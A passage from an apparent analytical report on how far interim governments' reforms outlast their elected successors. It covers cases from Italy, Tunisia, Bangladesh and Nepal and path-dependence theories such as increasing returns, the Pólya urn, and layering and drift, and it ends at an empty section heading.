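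Monti's December decree also taxed people's main homes. Berlusconi's party had voted for that tax too, but it campaigned against it in the 2013 election and then joined a coalition that removed it for most homeowners within the year. So a party that votes for a measure may not keep supporting it. Removing the tax benefited homeowners at once, and the coalition could replace the roughly €4 billion a year it had raised. Fully repealing the pension reform would have cost far more and for decades, while Italy still had to persuade investors to buy its debt.

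Parliament loosened the rules on dismissing workers in 2012. The reform lasted, and Matteo Renzi's elected government extended it in 2015 by loosening the rules further. A plan to cut the total number of provinces across most regions from 86 to 51 failed. Monti's cabinet issued it as an emergency decree in November 2012, but parliament let it lapse, and in 2013 the Constitutional Court ruled that governments couldn't use emergency decrees for such a reorganisation.

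The same parliament wrote a balanced-budget rule into the constitution in April 2012, with the two-thirds majorities needed to avoid a referendum. The rule remains, but it lets parliament authorise borrowing in exceptional circumstances, and Italy has continued to run deficits.

The pension reform probably needed the existing parliament's vote to survive, as the fate of the provinces plan suggests, but the home tax shows that such a vote wasn't enough. It is impossible to tell from one country how much the vote mattered compared with the pressure of Italy's debt. Monti lost some of his standing as a neutral figure. After Berlusconi's party withdrew its support in December 2012, he led a new centrist coalition into the election and won about a tenth of the vote.

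### Tunisia in 2011

Tunisia had no comparable parliament to rely on. After President Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011, protest leaders negotiated with what remained of the old elite. A series of cabinets followed, each with fewer members of the old regime. Henneberg refers to these cabinets, together with the committees of politicians and activists that worked beside them, as the Tunisian Provisional Administration. It began handing over power to an elected assembly on 23 October 2011.

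The High Authority for the Achievement of the Objectives of the Revolution, a committee that included parties and civil society groups, advised the government and drafted the electoral rules. These rules provided for proportional representation and an independent election commission, and barred many officials of the old ruling party from standing. The elected assembly made the commission permanent in 2012, and the 2014 constitution protected it. The assembly also kept proportional representation for later elections but dropped the ban on former officials.

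Tunisia's two surviving arrangements, the election commission and proportional representation, lasted about a decade before President Kais Saied changed them in 2022. Saied, who had suspended parliament the year before, replaced proportional representation with single-member districts and took control of appointments to the commission, which still exists. The interim drafters' first elected successors had accepted these rules, which is more than many interim governments manage, but the rules didn't survive a president who was willing to govern by decree.

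Henneberg compares Tunisia with Libya, where the National Transitional Council formed in Benghazi while Muammar Qadhafi was still in power. The Council wrote a constitutional declaration and planned elections, which took place in July 2012, 17 months after it formed. Both countries managed a first handover, but armed militias soon overwhelmed Libya's elected congress. Tunisia's assembly deadlocked in 2013, and Henneberg notes that people from the first provisional administration helped it finish the constitution. According to Buril, organisations of workers, employers, lawyers and human rights defenders pushed the parties towards a settlement, and the unions could threaten a national strike. A non-party cabinet then replaced Tunisia's elected government until the 2014 elections.

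Henneberg argues that decisions made in the first months shaped these different paths, though she accepts that the countries also started from very different conditions. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the decisions from that of the starting conditions. Libya had a civil war and many armed groups, so the same decisions might well have failed there.

### What the comparative studies find

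The broader studies agree that politics matters more than good design. Forster wrote his review for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, after a meeting of experts and practitioners in December 2019. He concludes that ideas of good design often play a minor role because the parties bargain over interim institutions and the stronger side gets better terms. He compares an interim government to a bridge that can collapse if it carries too many reforms at once. An election alone may require a new commission, a census, new district boundaries and a new law on parties, and a dispute over any of them can hold up the rest.

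Strasheim's *Interim Governments* (2014), a paper for the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA), examines governments formed after armed conflict. In sub-Saharan Africa, more than 60 per cent of armed conflicts were followed by an interim government. Strasheim calls the record of these governments mixed, but says that power-sharing governments such as Liberia's and international ones such as Kosovo's did best at advancing peace and democracy. That ranking could partly reflect the troops and money that often come with international involvement.

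Strasheim's later research, *Interim Governments and the Stability of Peace* (2017), gives less weight to the type of government. It combines a statistical analysis of interim governments from 1989 to 2012 with detailed work on Nepal, Angola and Cambodia. The statistical part estimates how different features change the risk that peace will break down after the interim period. The reforms that interim governments carried out explained lasting peace better than their institutional design did. The evidence was strongest for bringing rebel armies and parallel administrations under the interim government's authority, which Libya's Council failed to do with the militias.

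Buril's study for IFES gives the most practical advice, but it rests largely on selected successes. She combined existing research with interviews of five current and former colleagues, and looked for specific measures that people thought had helped. She includes failures such as Mali and Bolivia as warnings, but she doesn't compare all the governments that tried a measure with all those that didn't, so her study can't show how often the advice works. IFIT's guide has a similar limit, since it draws on expert interviews and existing literature. Strasheim's study has the strongest design of the group, but it measures whether peace lasts, not whether the interim government's laws survive under the new parliament.

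### Short and long mandates

IFIT gives 6 to 18 months as the typical term, except under power-sharing agreements, which often run longer. A short term helps protect legitimacy, because people may tolerate an unelected cabinet for a few months, but the longer it stays, the more its reforms look like an excuse to keep power. Short transitions also cost less, and Forster points out that foreign donors prefer them because they fit their funding cycles, though that is a poor reason to choose one. A short transition worked in Czechoslovakia in 1989–90, where the transitional government held elections in less than seven months, helped by dissident groups that had prepared for change before the communists fell.

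Many countries start with much less. Voter rolls may be useless, and new parties may have no organisation outside the capital. An early election then favours whoever was already organised. Tunisia moved its first vote from July to October 2011 because the election commission needed more time, and the delay did little lasting damage. Promising too much is dangerous, however. Haiti's transitional leader announced elections for November 2025, but the head of the electoral council later said a vote before February 2026 was impossible, and the council then set new dates in August and December 2026. The repeated delays left many Haitians doubting that the vote would happen.

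A longer mandate also gives a new commission time to hire staff, make decisions and win supporters who will defend it. But 18 months is short for that, and an interim government that stays for years to protect its reforms will lose the public trust those reforms need. IFIT proposes agreeing at the start on the conditions for an extension, such as whether the country is ready to hold a vote, so that the government can't invent a reason later. Forster suggests leaving slower reforms to existing institutions or to the period after the transition. This keeps the election on schedule but leaves the unfinished work to party politicians who may not want it. Bangladesh's interim government took that risk in February 2026, when it put its larger reforms to a referendum on the same day as the parliamentary election.

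## Bangladesh 2024-2026: which interim reforms survived the first elected parliament

Bangladesh's interim government issued 133 ordinances in 18 months and put a package of constitutional changes to a referendum. The parliament elected on the day of the referendum turned most of the ordinances into law within a month, but it dropped the ones that would have done most to free courts and watchdogs from ministers' control. In December 2026, it was still waiting for a committee's report on the constitution.

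### An earlier experiment with neutral governments

Bangladesh's constitution once provided for an interim government to oversee each general election. Mass protests forced out the military ruler Hussain Muhammad Ershad in December 1990, and the chief justice led a neutral government that held an election early the next year. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) won. Its main rival, the Awami League, later demanded the same arrangement for every election and boycotted the vote of February 1996. The BNP, left almost alone in parliament, gave in and passed the Thirteenth Amendment that March. The amendment required a non-party caretaker government to take over at the end of each parliament and hold an election within 90 days. Its head would normally be the most recently retired chief justice.

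The party that had last governed lost all three elections held under this system, in 1996, 2001 and 2008. But politicians learned to manipulate it. In 2004 the BNP raised the retirement age for judges, which the Awami League saw as a way to choose the next caretaker. The dispute led to street violence in 2006, and an army-backed caretaker government then stayed in power for almost two years. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled the Thirteenth Amendment unconstitutional, though it said the system could be used for two more elections. The Awami League, by then back in power with more than two-thirds of the seats, abolished the system within weeks. Buril and Shein (2026), in *Free at Last*, note that fraud allegations and opposition boycotts marred the next three elections.

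The Awami League had therefore fought for the caretaker rule in opposition and abolished it in government, while the BNP had adopted it reluctantly and later campaigned to bring it back. In November 2025 the Supreme Court reversed its 2011 ruling and restored the caretaker system for elections after 2026. Parliament may still have to act. When the parliamentary committee on the constitution met lawyers and academics in October 2026, most of them thought that only a formal amendment could put the ruling into the constitution, according to *Constitutional amendment body*, a report in the Dhaka daily Prothom Alo. They were still discussing who should lead a caretaker government.

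### From the uprising to the referendum

No caretaker clause was in force when Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina of the Awami League fled on 5 August 2024. Muhammad Yunus, an economist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, took office three days later with the consent of the main remaining parties, the army and the Supreme Court.

In October 2024 his government set up six reform commissions, on the constitution, elections, public administration, the judiciary, the police and the Anti-Corruption Commission, and it later added five more. A National Consensus Commission then spent eight months discussing the first six commissions' proposals with more than 30 parties. These talks produced the July National Charter, which the parties signed on 17 October 2025. According to Prothom Alo's *Fundamental state reforms have made no progress*, the charter contained 84 proposals, 48 of them constitutional. The proposals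 included a new upper house, different ways of appointing people to constitutional bodies, and a ban on the prime minister holding several posts at once.

The BNP signed the charter but recorded its dissent from some proposals, including the design of the upper house. The charter would distribute upper-house seats by each party's share of the national vote and require a simple majority there for constitutional amendments. The BNP wanted to distribute the seats by each party's share of lower-house seats. With single-member districts, a party can easily win two-thirds of the lower-house seats with half of the vote. In a 100-member upper house, that party would have about 67 seats under the BNP's plan and could amend the constitution alone. Under the charter's plan, it would have about 50 and would need at least one vote from another party.

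In November 2025 the president issued an order to carry out the constitutional part of the charter. Voters would first have to approve it in a referendum. The new members of parliament would then take two oaths, one as legislators and one as members of a Constitutional Reform Council, which would have 180 working days from its first session to change the constitution. The referendum put forward the Consensus Commission's proposals without the BNP's dissents.

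The election and the referendum took place together on 12 February 2026, with a turnout of nearly 60 per cent. The BNP won enough seats to amend the constitution on its own. Golam Rasul's *How Will There Be National Consensus on the July Charter and the Referendum?* cites a revised official count in which 68.26 per cent of valid referendum votes were in favour. About 7.4 million ballots, or a tenth of those cast, were invalid.

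Rasul accepts the result but points out that voters had to give one answer to the whole package. Someone who wanted independent courts but disliked the upper house could not support one and reject the other. The interim government had also campaigned openly for a "yes" while its own district officials ran the vote. Rasul thinks the margin was too wide for this to put the outcome in doubt, though he would separate campaigning from running the vote in future.

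### Thirty days to approve 133 ordinances

An ordinance in Bangladesh is a decree that the president issues, on the government's advice, when parliament isn't sitting. It has the force of law, but the government must lay it before parliament when it next meets, and it lapses after 30 days unless parliament approves it. Monti's decrees in Italy needed similar approval, but from the parliament that had voted him into office, whereas the Yunus government's ordinances went to a parliament elected after they were issued.

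The new government laid all 133 ordinances before parliament on 12 March, so any that parliament did not approve by 10 April would lapse. A special committee recommended approving 113, repealing 4 and holding back 16 for further review, according to Prothom Alo's *Setbacks in institutional reforms*. Parliament approved 110, some with amendments, and repealed 7. The other 16 lapsed because the government never introduced them as bills, so the BNP could get rid of them without a vote.

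The losses included most of the interim government's work on independent institutions:

| Subject | What the interim ordinance did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court judges | A council led by the chief justice recommended candidates | The president again appoints judges on the prime minister's advice, after consulting the chief justice |
| Lower courts | A secretariat under the chief justice controlled judges' postings, promotions and discipline | The ordinance lapsed, and the secretariat lost its basis in statute |
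| Human rights | The National Human Rights Commission could investigate the security forces | A law of September 2026 limits that power |
| Disappearances | The Human Rights Commission investigated cases | A law of September 2026 gives investigations to the police |
| Corruption | The Anti-Corruption Commission gained members and wider powers to investigate | The commission was back under its old law by August 2026 |
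| Police | A new Police Commission | Parliament had received no replacement bill by August 2026 |

Supporters of the court secretariat could also rely on a High Court judgment, but the Supreme Court's Appellate Division suspended it on 9 June, as BSS's *Appellate Division stays HC verdict on SC secretariat* (2026) reported.

The approved ordinances covered the central bank, energy regulation, cyber security, the civil service, constituency boundaries and criminal procedure, among other subjects. One allowed the government to ban the Awami League's political activities, and another allowed a tribunal to try a political party for crimes against humanity. Parliament also approved immunity for people who took part in the uprising and several ordinances that only changed names. It added a clause to the law on failing banks that made it easier for former owners to get their banks back, but after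 criticism the government considered removing the clause.

Parliament approved about 83 per cent of the interim government's ordinances, a high share for an unelected government's decrees, although the home minister, Salahuddin Ahmed, told Prothom Alo that it had approved almost all of them. Because a change of name counts as much as a new way of appointing Supreme Court judges, this figure is a poor measure of how much of the reform programme survived.

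### The human rights commission's new law

In April the BNP said it would bring the lapsed measures back as stronger bills. The human rights commission measure is the best test of that promise because its replacement has passed.

A caretaker government created the commission by ordinance in 2007, and the Awami League re-established it by statute in 2009. Under the 2009 law, when somebody accused the security forces of abuse, the commission could only ask the government for a report. The interim government's ordinance let it investigate the security forces directly. The ordinance also made appointments more independent, gave the commission more control over its money and staff, and created a unit to inspect places of detention. The commission's chairman and members resigned after the ordinance lapsed.

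Parliament passed the new law on 6 September, after opposition members had walked out. Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh* (2026) says that the commission must again begin by asking the accused agency for a report, although a vague clause seems to let it open its own inquiry if the agency doesn't reply or replies unsatisfactorily. A column in Prothom Alo, *Two Human Rights Laws and the Question of International Trust*, says that camera footage, phone data, custody registers and medical records could disappear before the commission starts its own work. The government also regained control of appointments.

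The new law only partly returns to the 2009 rules. The commission can issue interim orders to protect victims and keeps a unit for preventing torture, according to BSS's *JS passes 3 bills including Enforced Disappearance Bill, Human Rights Commission Bill* (2026). Human Rights Watch says this unit is less independent than the one in the ordinance. The anti-corruption group Transparency International Bangladesh (TIB) credited the parliamentary committee with some improvements, including removing a rule that required inspectors to get permission before visiting non-military detention centres. But *TIB's Concern over Powers of Independent Investigation*, in Prothom Alo, reports that TIB still considered the limits on investigating the security forces a basic weakness.

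Parliament passed a similarly mixed law on disappearances the same day. It makes enforced disappearance a separate crime punishable by life imprisonment, or by death in the worst cases, and gives families the right to learn what happened. But the police will investigate, and TIB notes that police officers were among those accused in past disappearances. Amnesty International welcomed the law but asked for changes, including removing the death penalty, according to Prothom Alo's *Amnesty voices concern over 3 laws in letter to Law Minister*.

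Human Rights Watch acknowledges that killings and disappearances have fallen sharply since Hasina's rule. They have fallen even though parliament discarded some of the safeguards in the ordinances meant to prevent them. The decline could be due to the change of government rather than to any rule. If so, it depends on the present government's continued restraint, and Human Rights Watch says that this government is holding hundreds of perceived opponents in arbitrary detention.

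### Had the interim government already weakened its reforms?

TIB argues that much of the damage to the reforms happened before the election. On 12 January 2026, a month before the vote, it published a review of eight ordinances and accused the interim government of giving in to senior civil servants. Prothom Alo's *Genuine reform derailed as interim govt bows to reform-resistant forces* (2026) reports that the anti-corruption ordinance left out an independent committee for selecting commissioners and reviewing their work, although every party had accepted the idea without dissent. The police ordinance put two of the government's most senior officials on the panel that would choose the Police Commission. TIB called the human rights ordinance a milestone because it covered the army and the intelligence agencies, but objected to the last-minute addition of the cabinet secretary to the selection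 committee.

TIB's director, Iftekharuzzaman, had headed the interim government's commission on anti-corruption reform. In a later interview with Prothom Alo, he said that the government had largely ignored the commissions' reports when it drafted ordinances and had excluded his commission from work on the anti-corruption law. In his view, most of the 133 ordinances strengthened the executive. He was judging the treatment of his own report, so he may be harsher than an outsider, but his complaints about the selection panels refer to specific clauses that anyone can check.

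Iftekharuzzaman described the human rights ordinance and several of the judicial ordinances as comparatively well designed. Parliament did not keep them. If he is right about the rest, many of the 110 ordinances that survived had never threatened the new government's power, so their survival is weak evidence that interim reforms can last.

### Did survival follow the successor's interests?

On the whole, the measures that the BNP dropped would have limited what its ministers could do, and the ones it kept included restrictions on its oldest rival. The BNP's signature on the charter made little difference. It had objected to a constitutional council for choosing judges and was one of 32 parties that had agreed to a separate court secretariat, but it let the ordinances on both lapse.

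The BNP said these ordinances needed more work. That was reasonable in April, since parliament had 30 days for 133 texts and even TIB thought some of them were poor. By TIB's account, the country lost little when the police ordinance lapsed. But shortage of time can't explain the September human rights law. The government had had five more months by then, and it chose to give the commission less power to investigate than the ordinance had given it.

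This isn't a clean test, because a selfish motive is easy to find once a decision is known, and the BNP also kept ordinances in which it had no obvious stake. In a better test, someone who didn't know which ordinances had survived would score all 133 by how tightly they constrained the government, then compare the scores with the results.

The BNP has since used ordinances itself. Ajker Patrika's *Solar Power Installation Bill Placed in Parliament* reports that it issued one on solar power on 19 October 2026, while parliament was in recess, laid it before parliament on a Monday in November and introduced a bill to replace it the next day. An opposition member complained that the government was bypassing parliament. The ordinance faced the same legal test as Yunus's, but a government with a large majority has little reason to worry about that test.

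### The constitutional package

The constitutional changes depended even more directly on the election winners, because the Reform Council could not form unless the new members of parliament agreed to join it. Members from Jamaat-e-Islami, the Islamist party that leads the opposition, and its ally the National Citizen Party took the second oath. The BNP's members took only the first, so the council never formed.

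*Interim govt's referendum ordinance was 'beyond legal authority', says law minister* (2026) reports that the law minister, Md Asaduzzaman, set out the BNP's legal case again on 1 December, arguing that neither an order nor an ordinance can change the constitution. He described the charter as a memorandum of understanding that morally obliges the parties. In his view, a party that dissented from part of it could put its own version in its manifesto and carry that out if it won. He said the BNP accepted three and a half of the four parts of the referendum question. The government prefers to use Article 142 of the constitution, which lets two-thirds of all members of parliament pass an amendment.

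The opposition replies that voters have already decided, and that parliament should carry out the referendum result through the council they approved. The Daily Star opinion article *Citizens have already answered the 'amendment or reform' question* (2026) argues that the charter "was no party manifesto" because it came out of 11 commissions and months of talks with about 30 parties.

The BNP probably has the better legal argument. The constitution expressly bars ordinances from altering it, and the interim government had no elected parliament to pass an amendment. But this argument only concerns which procedure to use. The BNP has the votes to pass all 48 constitutional proposals under Article 142, so legal doubts about the council can't explain why the party would change their content.

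The referendum doesn't settle the content of the reforms either. On 12 February most voters approved a package without the BNP's dissents, and the same electorate gave the BNP a huge majority on a manifesto that included them. Each side can claim a mandate. Holding both votes together avoided a longer transition, as Buril and Shein point out, but it also left nobody with the authority to decide which result prevails.

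On 13 July parliament set up a special committee, chaired by the home minister, to recommend amendments. Five of its 17 places were reserved for the opposition, which walked out and named nobody, so the committee began with 12 members. The committee is considering the BNP's manifesto alongside the charter, and people familiar with its work told Prothom Alo in August that the manifesto would take priority where the two differed. In early November, *Who has the mandate to change Bangladesh's Constitution* (Hossain, 2026) reported the home minister's warning that the government couldn't wait for the opposition indefinitely, though a committee member said the government didn't want to act alone.

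The committee held its eleventh meeting on 3 December, after nine consultations, and hoped to finish its report that month, according to *Parliamentary committee targets December for recommendations on constitutional changes* (2026). No opposition member had joined, though the committee said they still could. The BNP's route has not yet been much slower than the one it rejected, since the Reform Council's 180 working days would have lasted until at least late November if it had first met in mid-March. But the change of route has affected who controls the result, because the BNP, which objected to the charter's upper house, now leads the committee that will recommend that chamber's design.

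### Nepal's narrower transition

Nepal had a similar uprising a year later, but its interim government had much less to do. Youth-led protests on 8 and 9 September 2025 brought down the government, and Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, became interim prime minister that week. Her main task was to organise an election, which took place in March 2026. The Rastriya Swatantra Party (RSP), founded only in 2022, won, and its candidate Balendra Shah formed a government on 27 March.

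Karki's government left constitutional change to the election's winners. A task force under Shah's chief adviser spent months consulting former leaders, lawyers and civil society groups. The RSP has talked about a directly elected head of government, the abolition of provincial assemblies and a non-party upper house. Karki's government had produced no charter and held no referendum, so the RSP cannot be accused of defying either. But protesters who wanted particular reforms could hold the new government only to the RSP's own promises. The Kathmandu Post's *In 100 days, RSP government delivers just a third of planned actions* (2026) found that the government had carried out 38 of its 100 commitments by early July, although some of the deadlines were up to 1,000 days away.

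The RSP also can't change the constitution alone. An amendment needs two-thirds of the upper house, where the party had no seats in July. Nepali Times' *Making amends* estimated that the party would need at least three years to win enough seats, even if it swept the coming local and provincial elections. Nepal's older parties can therefore block constitutional amendments of the kind that the BNP can pass by itself in Bangladesh's single-chamber parliament. The upper house proposed in the July Charter would have given Bangladesh's smaller parties a similar power.

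## Why some early rules become costly to reverse

Bangladesh's new parliament let 16 ordinances lapse. All were less than two years old, so few officials, lawyers or companies had come to depend on them. A twenty-year-old rule is usually harder to remove, because people have trained for it, planned around it and organised to defend it. Economists explain this with increasing returns, where an option becomes more attractive to each new user as more people choose it.

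### Four sources of increasing returns

The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers can use either side of the road. At first they use both, and neither side is inherently better. Once more drivers happen to use one side, that side becomes safer, and soon everybody uses it. Drivers in continental Europe keep right for much the same reason, although an army made the first choice in many countries.

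Arthur later named four conditions that produce increasing returns: set-up costs, learning, coordination and adaptive expectations. Pierson, building on the economic historian Douglass North, argues that institutions often meet all four.

Set-up costs are high for most new institutions. The PCAOB had to hire inspectors, register audit firms and write procedures before it could inspect anyone, and a replacement would have to pay for much of that again. Pierson argues that the original spending still matters, despite economists' usual advice to ignore money already spent, because it continues to produce benefits that a replacement could match only after a large new investment.

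People also learn to use a rule better with practice. After 1958, European lawyers and judges learned how to bring a national dispute before the European Court of Justice under Article 177. Switching to a different procedure, even one that was better in theory, would have made much of that experience useless.

Some rules help people coordinate, so they become more useful as more people follow them. A land registry is of little use to a buyer if banks and courts ignore it, but once they rely on it, every seller has a reason to register. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, stresses that shared experience gives people compatible expectations, so they can coordinate without anybody directing them.

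Adaptive expectations can strengthen or weaken a rule before there is evidence of how well it works. While Bangladesh's court secretariat existed, a judge who expected it to last could rule against a minister without fearing a bad posting, but one who expected parliament to drop it had reason to be careful. If most judges are careful, such a body makes little difference and few people will fight to keep it. People have less reason to expect an interim government's rules to last, because they know that government will soon leave office.

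In politics, a rule can also create a constituency, a group that benefits from the rule and will defend it, as pensioners defend Social Security. Pierson thinks such groups also benefit from increasing returns, because founding one is expensive and people prefer to join a group they expect others to join. He cites work by the sociologist Theda Skocpol on American voluntary associations that at some point enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population (or half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least five decades, and ten were still above it at the end of the twentieth century. The study included only groups that had become very large, so it can't show how long an ordinary lobby lasts.

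A rule can also create opponents. Companies that pay for an inspector have a reason to organise against the inspector, and they may be richer than the people the inspector protects. People who gain authority from a rule can use that authority to change other rules in their favour, which Pierson adds to Arthur's list of sources of increasing returns.

### Is politics harder to reverse than a market?

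The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1995 that harmful lock-in should be rare in markets, because somebody can invest early in a better technology, patent it and profit when others switch. They also saw little point in calling an outcome inefficient if nobody could have known better at the time. Critics of the best-known example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, deny that a better layout lost out.

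Pierson leaves the argument about markets to economists, but says politics has much weaker ways to correct mistakes than markets do. Nobody can patent a better constitution, and a badly performing agency rarely has a competitor ready to take over its work. Voters also struggle to tell which institution caused a failure. Politicians face an election within a few years, while the benefits of changing course may take longer to arrive. In 1981, for example, Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, called the long-term finances of Social Security "some other guy's problem" and refused to spend political capital on them.

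But politicians' short time horizons don't protect every rule. A minister who weakens an anti-corruption commission gains freedom immediately, while the resulting corruption may come to light under a successor. Pierson's argument works best for rules whose repeal would do immediate harm. Repealing Italy's pension reform, for example, could have quickly raised the government's borrowing costs.

### The Pólya urn

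A game called the Pólya urn shows why early steps matter so much in an increasing-returns process. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Each turn, a player draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Each ball could represent a government agency that has adopted one of two complaints procedures, with each new agency copying the procedure of an existing agency chosen at random.

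After enough draws, the share of red balls settles down, but nobody can predict at the start where it will settle. If the urn now holds r red and b black balls, the expected final share of red is the present share, r/(r + b). The standard deviation, which measures how widely the final share would vary if people continued the game many times from this point, is

√[ rb / ((r + b)² (r + b + 1)) ]

| Balls in the urn | Draws so far | Expected final share of red | Standard deviation | Rise in red's share if the next ball is red |
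|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 black | 0 | 50% | 0.29 | 16.7 percentage points |
| 8 red, 4 black | 10 | 67% | 0.13 | 2.6 percentage points |
| 67 red, 33 black | 98 | 67% | 0.05 | 0.3 percentage points |

The first draw changes each colour's share about fifty times as much as the ninety-ninth. With 8 red balls and 4 black, black has about an 11 per cent chance of ending up with the majority. With 67 red and 33 black, black's chance is well under one in a thousand, although red holds about two-thirds of the balls in both cases.

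Red's eventual lead is not evidence of its quality, because the early draws were luck. Pierson argues that an institution, likewise, may have gained its lead by accident or for a reason that no longer applies. Researchers who find that an old institution serves some purpose today often assume, without checking, that people created it for that purpose.

The urn does not usually produce a single winner. At the start, every final share is equally likely, so the chance that either colour finishes with more than 99 per cent of the balls is only 2 per cent. A colour with two-thirds of the balls has exactly a two-thirds chance of being drawn next. One option takes everything only if the leader's chance of gaining the next user rises faster than its share.

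Arthur's own model has these stronger returns. It appears in the 1983 paper and again in Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, which made the idea famous. Suppose new towns choose one after another between two model charters, A and B. Half of the towns prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. A town's natural preference is worth 9 points, and each earlier adoption of a charter adds 2 points to that charter's value.

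Towns follow their own preferences at first, so A's lead over B rises and falls like the lead of heads over tails in a series of coin flips. But if A gets five towns ahead, its extra users are worth 10 points, and even a town that prefers B will choose A. Every later town also chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. One of the two charters is certain to get five towns ahead eventually, which takes 25 choices on average with these invented numbers.

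A small subsidy for the losing charter would then achieve nothing, because the other charter's advantage grows with every choice. A large enough subsidy could lead every new town to choose the losing charter instead. Arthur notes that both options can survive in this model if the benefits of wider use level off early enough.

### When will a successor repeal a rule?

Towns and drivers choose one at a time, but a parliament can repeal a rule for everybody in one vote. Increasing returns affect that vote by raising the reversal cost. A successor repeals a rule when its gain from repeal exceeds the reversal cost. If the cost starts at C and grows by k each year, and the gain is G, repeal stops being worthwhile after

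(G − C) / k years

As an illustration, suppose that repealing a rule would bring a successor a gain of 6, and that the cost of repeal starts at 2 and grows by 1 a year. After three years the cost is 5, so the successor still repeals the rule. After four years it is 6, so repeal no longer brings a net gain and lock-in begins.

If an interim government leaves after 18 months, the same rule has a reversal cost of only 3.5. To be safe by then, the rule would need either an initial cost of 4.5 or growth of about 2.7 a year. Its drafters can try to raise the initial cost through deliberate protections such as entrenchment, but growth depends on how quickly other people start to rely on the rule.

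A later government with more to gain could still repeal the rule. The assumption that repeal gets steadily harder is also a simplification. Repeal might suddenly become harder when the first pensioners receive their payments, or easier if the companies that supported a licensing scheme close down.

If a rule lapses by default, as Bangladesh's ordinances did, a successor government avoids most of the legislative work of repealing it, no matter how much people have started to rely on it.

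### Formal rules and informal power

A rule can be hard to repeal and still change little if the people it disadvantages regain influence by other means. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) distinguish between formal power, which political institutions allocate, and informal power, which comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to organise. A reform that gives ordinary citizens more formal power may lead an elite to seek more informal power through lobbying, bribery, control of parties or violence.

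Their model has a small elite and a large number of citizens. In each period the two sides compete, and the winner chooses the economic rules for that period and the political system for the next. Citizens are sometimes well organised and sometimes not, which the model treats as chance, and democracy gives them an extra advantage. The elite can spend money to increase its informal power. Citizens could do so too, but each has so little to gain individually that none of them pays. The elite wins if

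effectiveness × members × spending per member ≥ citizens' organisation + democratic advantage

Members of the elite keep spending until a little more would cost them as much as it brings in. In the simplest version of the model, they raise their spending just enough to cancel the advantage democracy gives citizens. Suppose that advantage is worth 20 units of power, the elite has ten members, and each unit of spending buys one unit of power. Each member then spends 2 units more than under a dictatorship, and the elite's preferred economic rules apply just as often as before. If democracy also makes the elite's spending less effective, the extra spending cancels only part of the advantage.

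The simplest version of the model also implies that a moderate increase in the citizens' advantage can make the elite more likely to win. The elite then has more to lose from future democracy, so its members spend more to prevent it. But if the advantage is large enough, spending stops being worthwhile and democracy becomes permanent. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that the first part of this result becomes uncertain when the elite's money buys less power in a democracy, which seems likely in many countries. That part is therefore a poor basis for advising drafters against modest reforms.

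They also consider what happens when political systems are harder to change than economic rules. Democracy may then survive for a long time while the elite continues to get the labour laws it wants, which they call captured democracy. Someone who judged the reform only by whether elections continued would consider it a success.

Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical example is the American South. After the Civil War, abolition and the extension of the vote to former slaves greatly changed formal power, but white landowners kept control of black workers through intimidation, lynching, restrictions on movement and, later, the removal of voting rights. Large plantations and low wages survived, and the South remained relatively poor until the middle of the twentieth century. By contrast, England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 strengthened Parliament and also ended trading monopolies and other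 privileges. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that political reform is more likely to last if it comes with economic reforms that reduce what the old elite can gain by fighting back.

The comparison is suggestive, but many of the people who gained from the English changes already had wealth and political experience, while most freed slaves had neither. The model shows that informal power could cancel a formal reform, but not how often this happens.

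In parts of Latin America, too, the rules changed repeatedly while a few people continued to control land and labour. Acemoglu (2009), in *Marshall Lectures 1*, notes that the Dominican Republic had 15 constitutions between 1844 and 1896, and that the hacienda, a large private estate, replaced the encomienda, a colonial grant of rights to indigenous people's labour or tribute. Acemoglu and Robinson's model explains this pattern only if the same elite stays in charge. They admit that in Bolivia, Mexico and parts of Africa, new elites took over and behaved much like the old ones, which requires a different explanation.

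### Layering, drift and conversion

Opponents can also weaken a rule slowly while leaving most of its text unchanged. In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen criticised the common view that institutions stay stable for long periods until a shock suddenly transforms them. Thelen and James Mahoney developed the argument further in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010).

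Layering means adding new rules on top of or beside old ones. For example, Congress kept the Sarbanes-Oxley requirement for an outside audit of internal controls but added exemptions for some companies in 2010 and 2012.

Drift occurs when a rule's effect changes because nobody updates it. The American federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 an hour from July 2009 to the end of 2025, while inflation reduced its purchasing power by about a third. Its opponents only had to block an increase to achieve this.

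Conversion means using an existing rule for a new purpose. Thelen's best-known example is a German law of 1897 that strengthened craft associations and their control over apprenticeships. The government wanted small artisans to counter the socialist labour movement, but unions later helped run the training system that developed from the law. The Japanese cabinet's 2014 reinterpretation of Article 9 is another example.

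Mahoney and Thelen expect the way a rule changes to depend on how easily its defenders can block changes and how much freedom officials have in interpreting or enforcing it. When the defenders are strong and officials have little freedom, opponents tend to add new rules alongside the old one (layering). If officials have a lot of freedom, drift is more likely, meaning the rule stays the same but its effects change with circumstances. When the defenders are weak, opponents can turn the rule to new purposes (conversion) if it is open to interpretation. They replace it outright if officials have little room to reinterpret it.

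The reversal condition can include these choices if a successor compares repeal with the alternatives. Suppose a government would gain 6 and lose 8 by repealing a law, but would gain 4 and lose 1 by cutting the responsible agency's budget. It will cut the budget and leave the law in force, so the larger loss from repeal protects the law's text but not the agency's work.

The PCAOB's recent history looks similar, because the SEC cut the Board's budget after an attempt to abolish it failed. But the SEC might have made the same cuts if nobody had tried to abolish the Board, so the order of events doesn't prove that the failed attempt led to the cuts.

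Pierson accepts Thelen's earlier warning that path dependence can make institutions look too static. In his view, change continues within limits until something erodes or overwhelms the processes that sustain an institution. Allowing for this change makes his theory more realistic but harder to test, because both stability and slow change can fit it.

### How to tell these explanations apart

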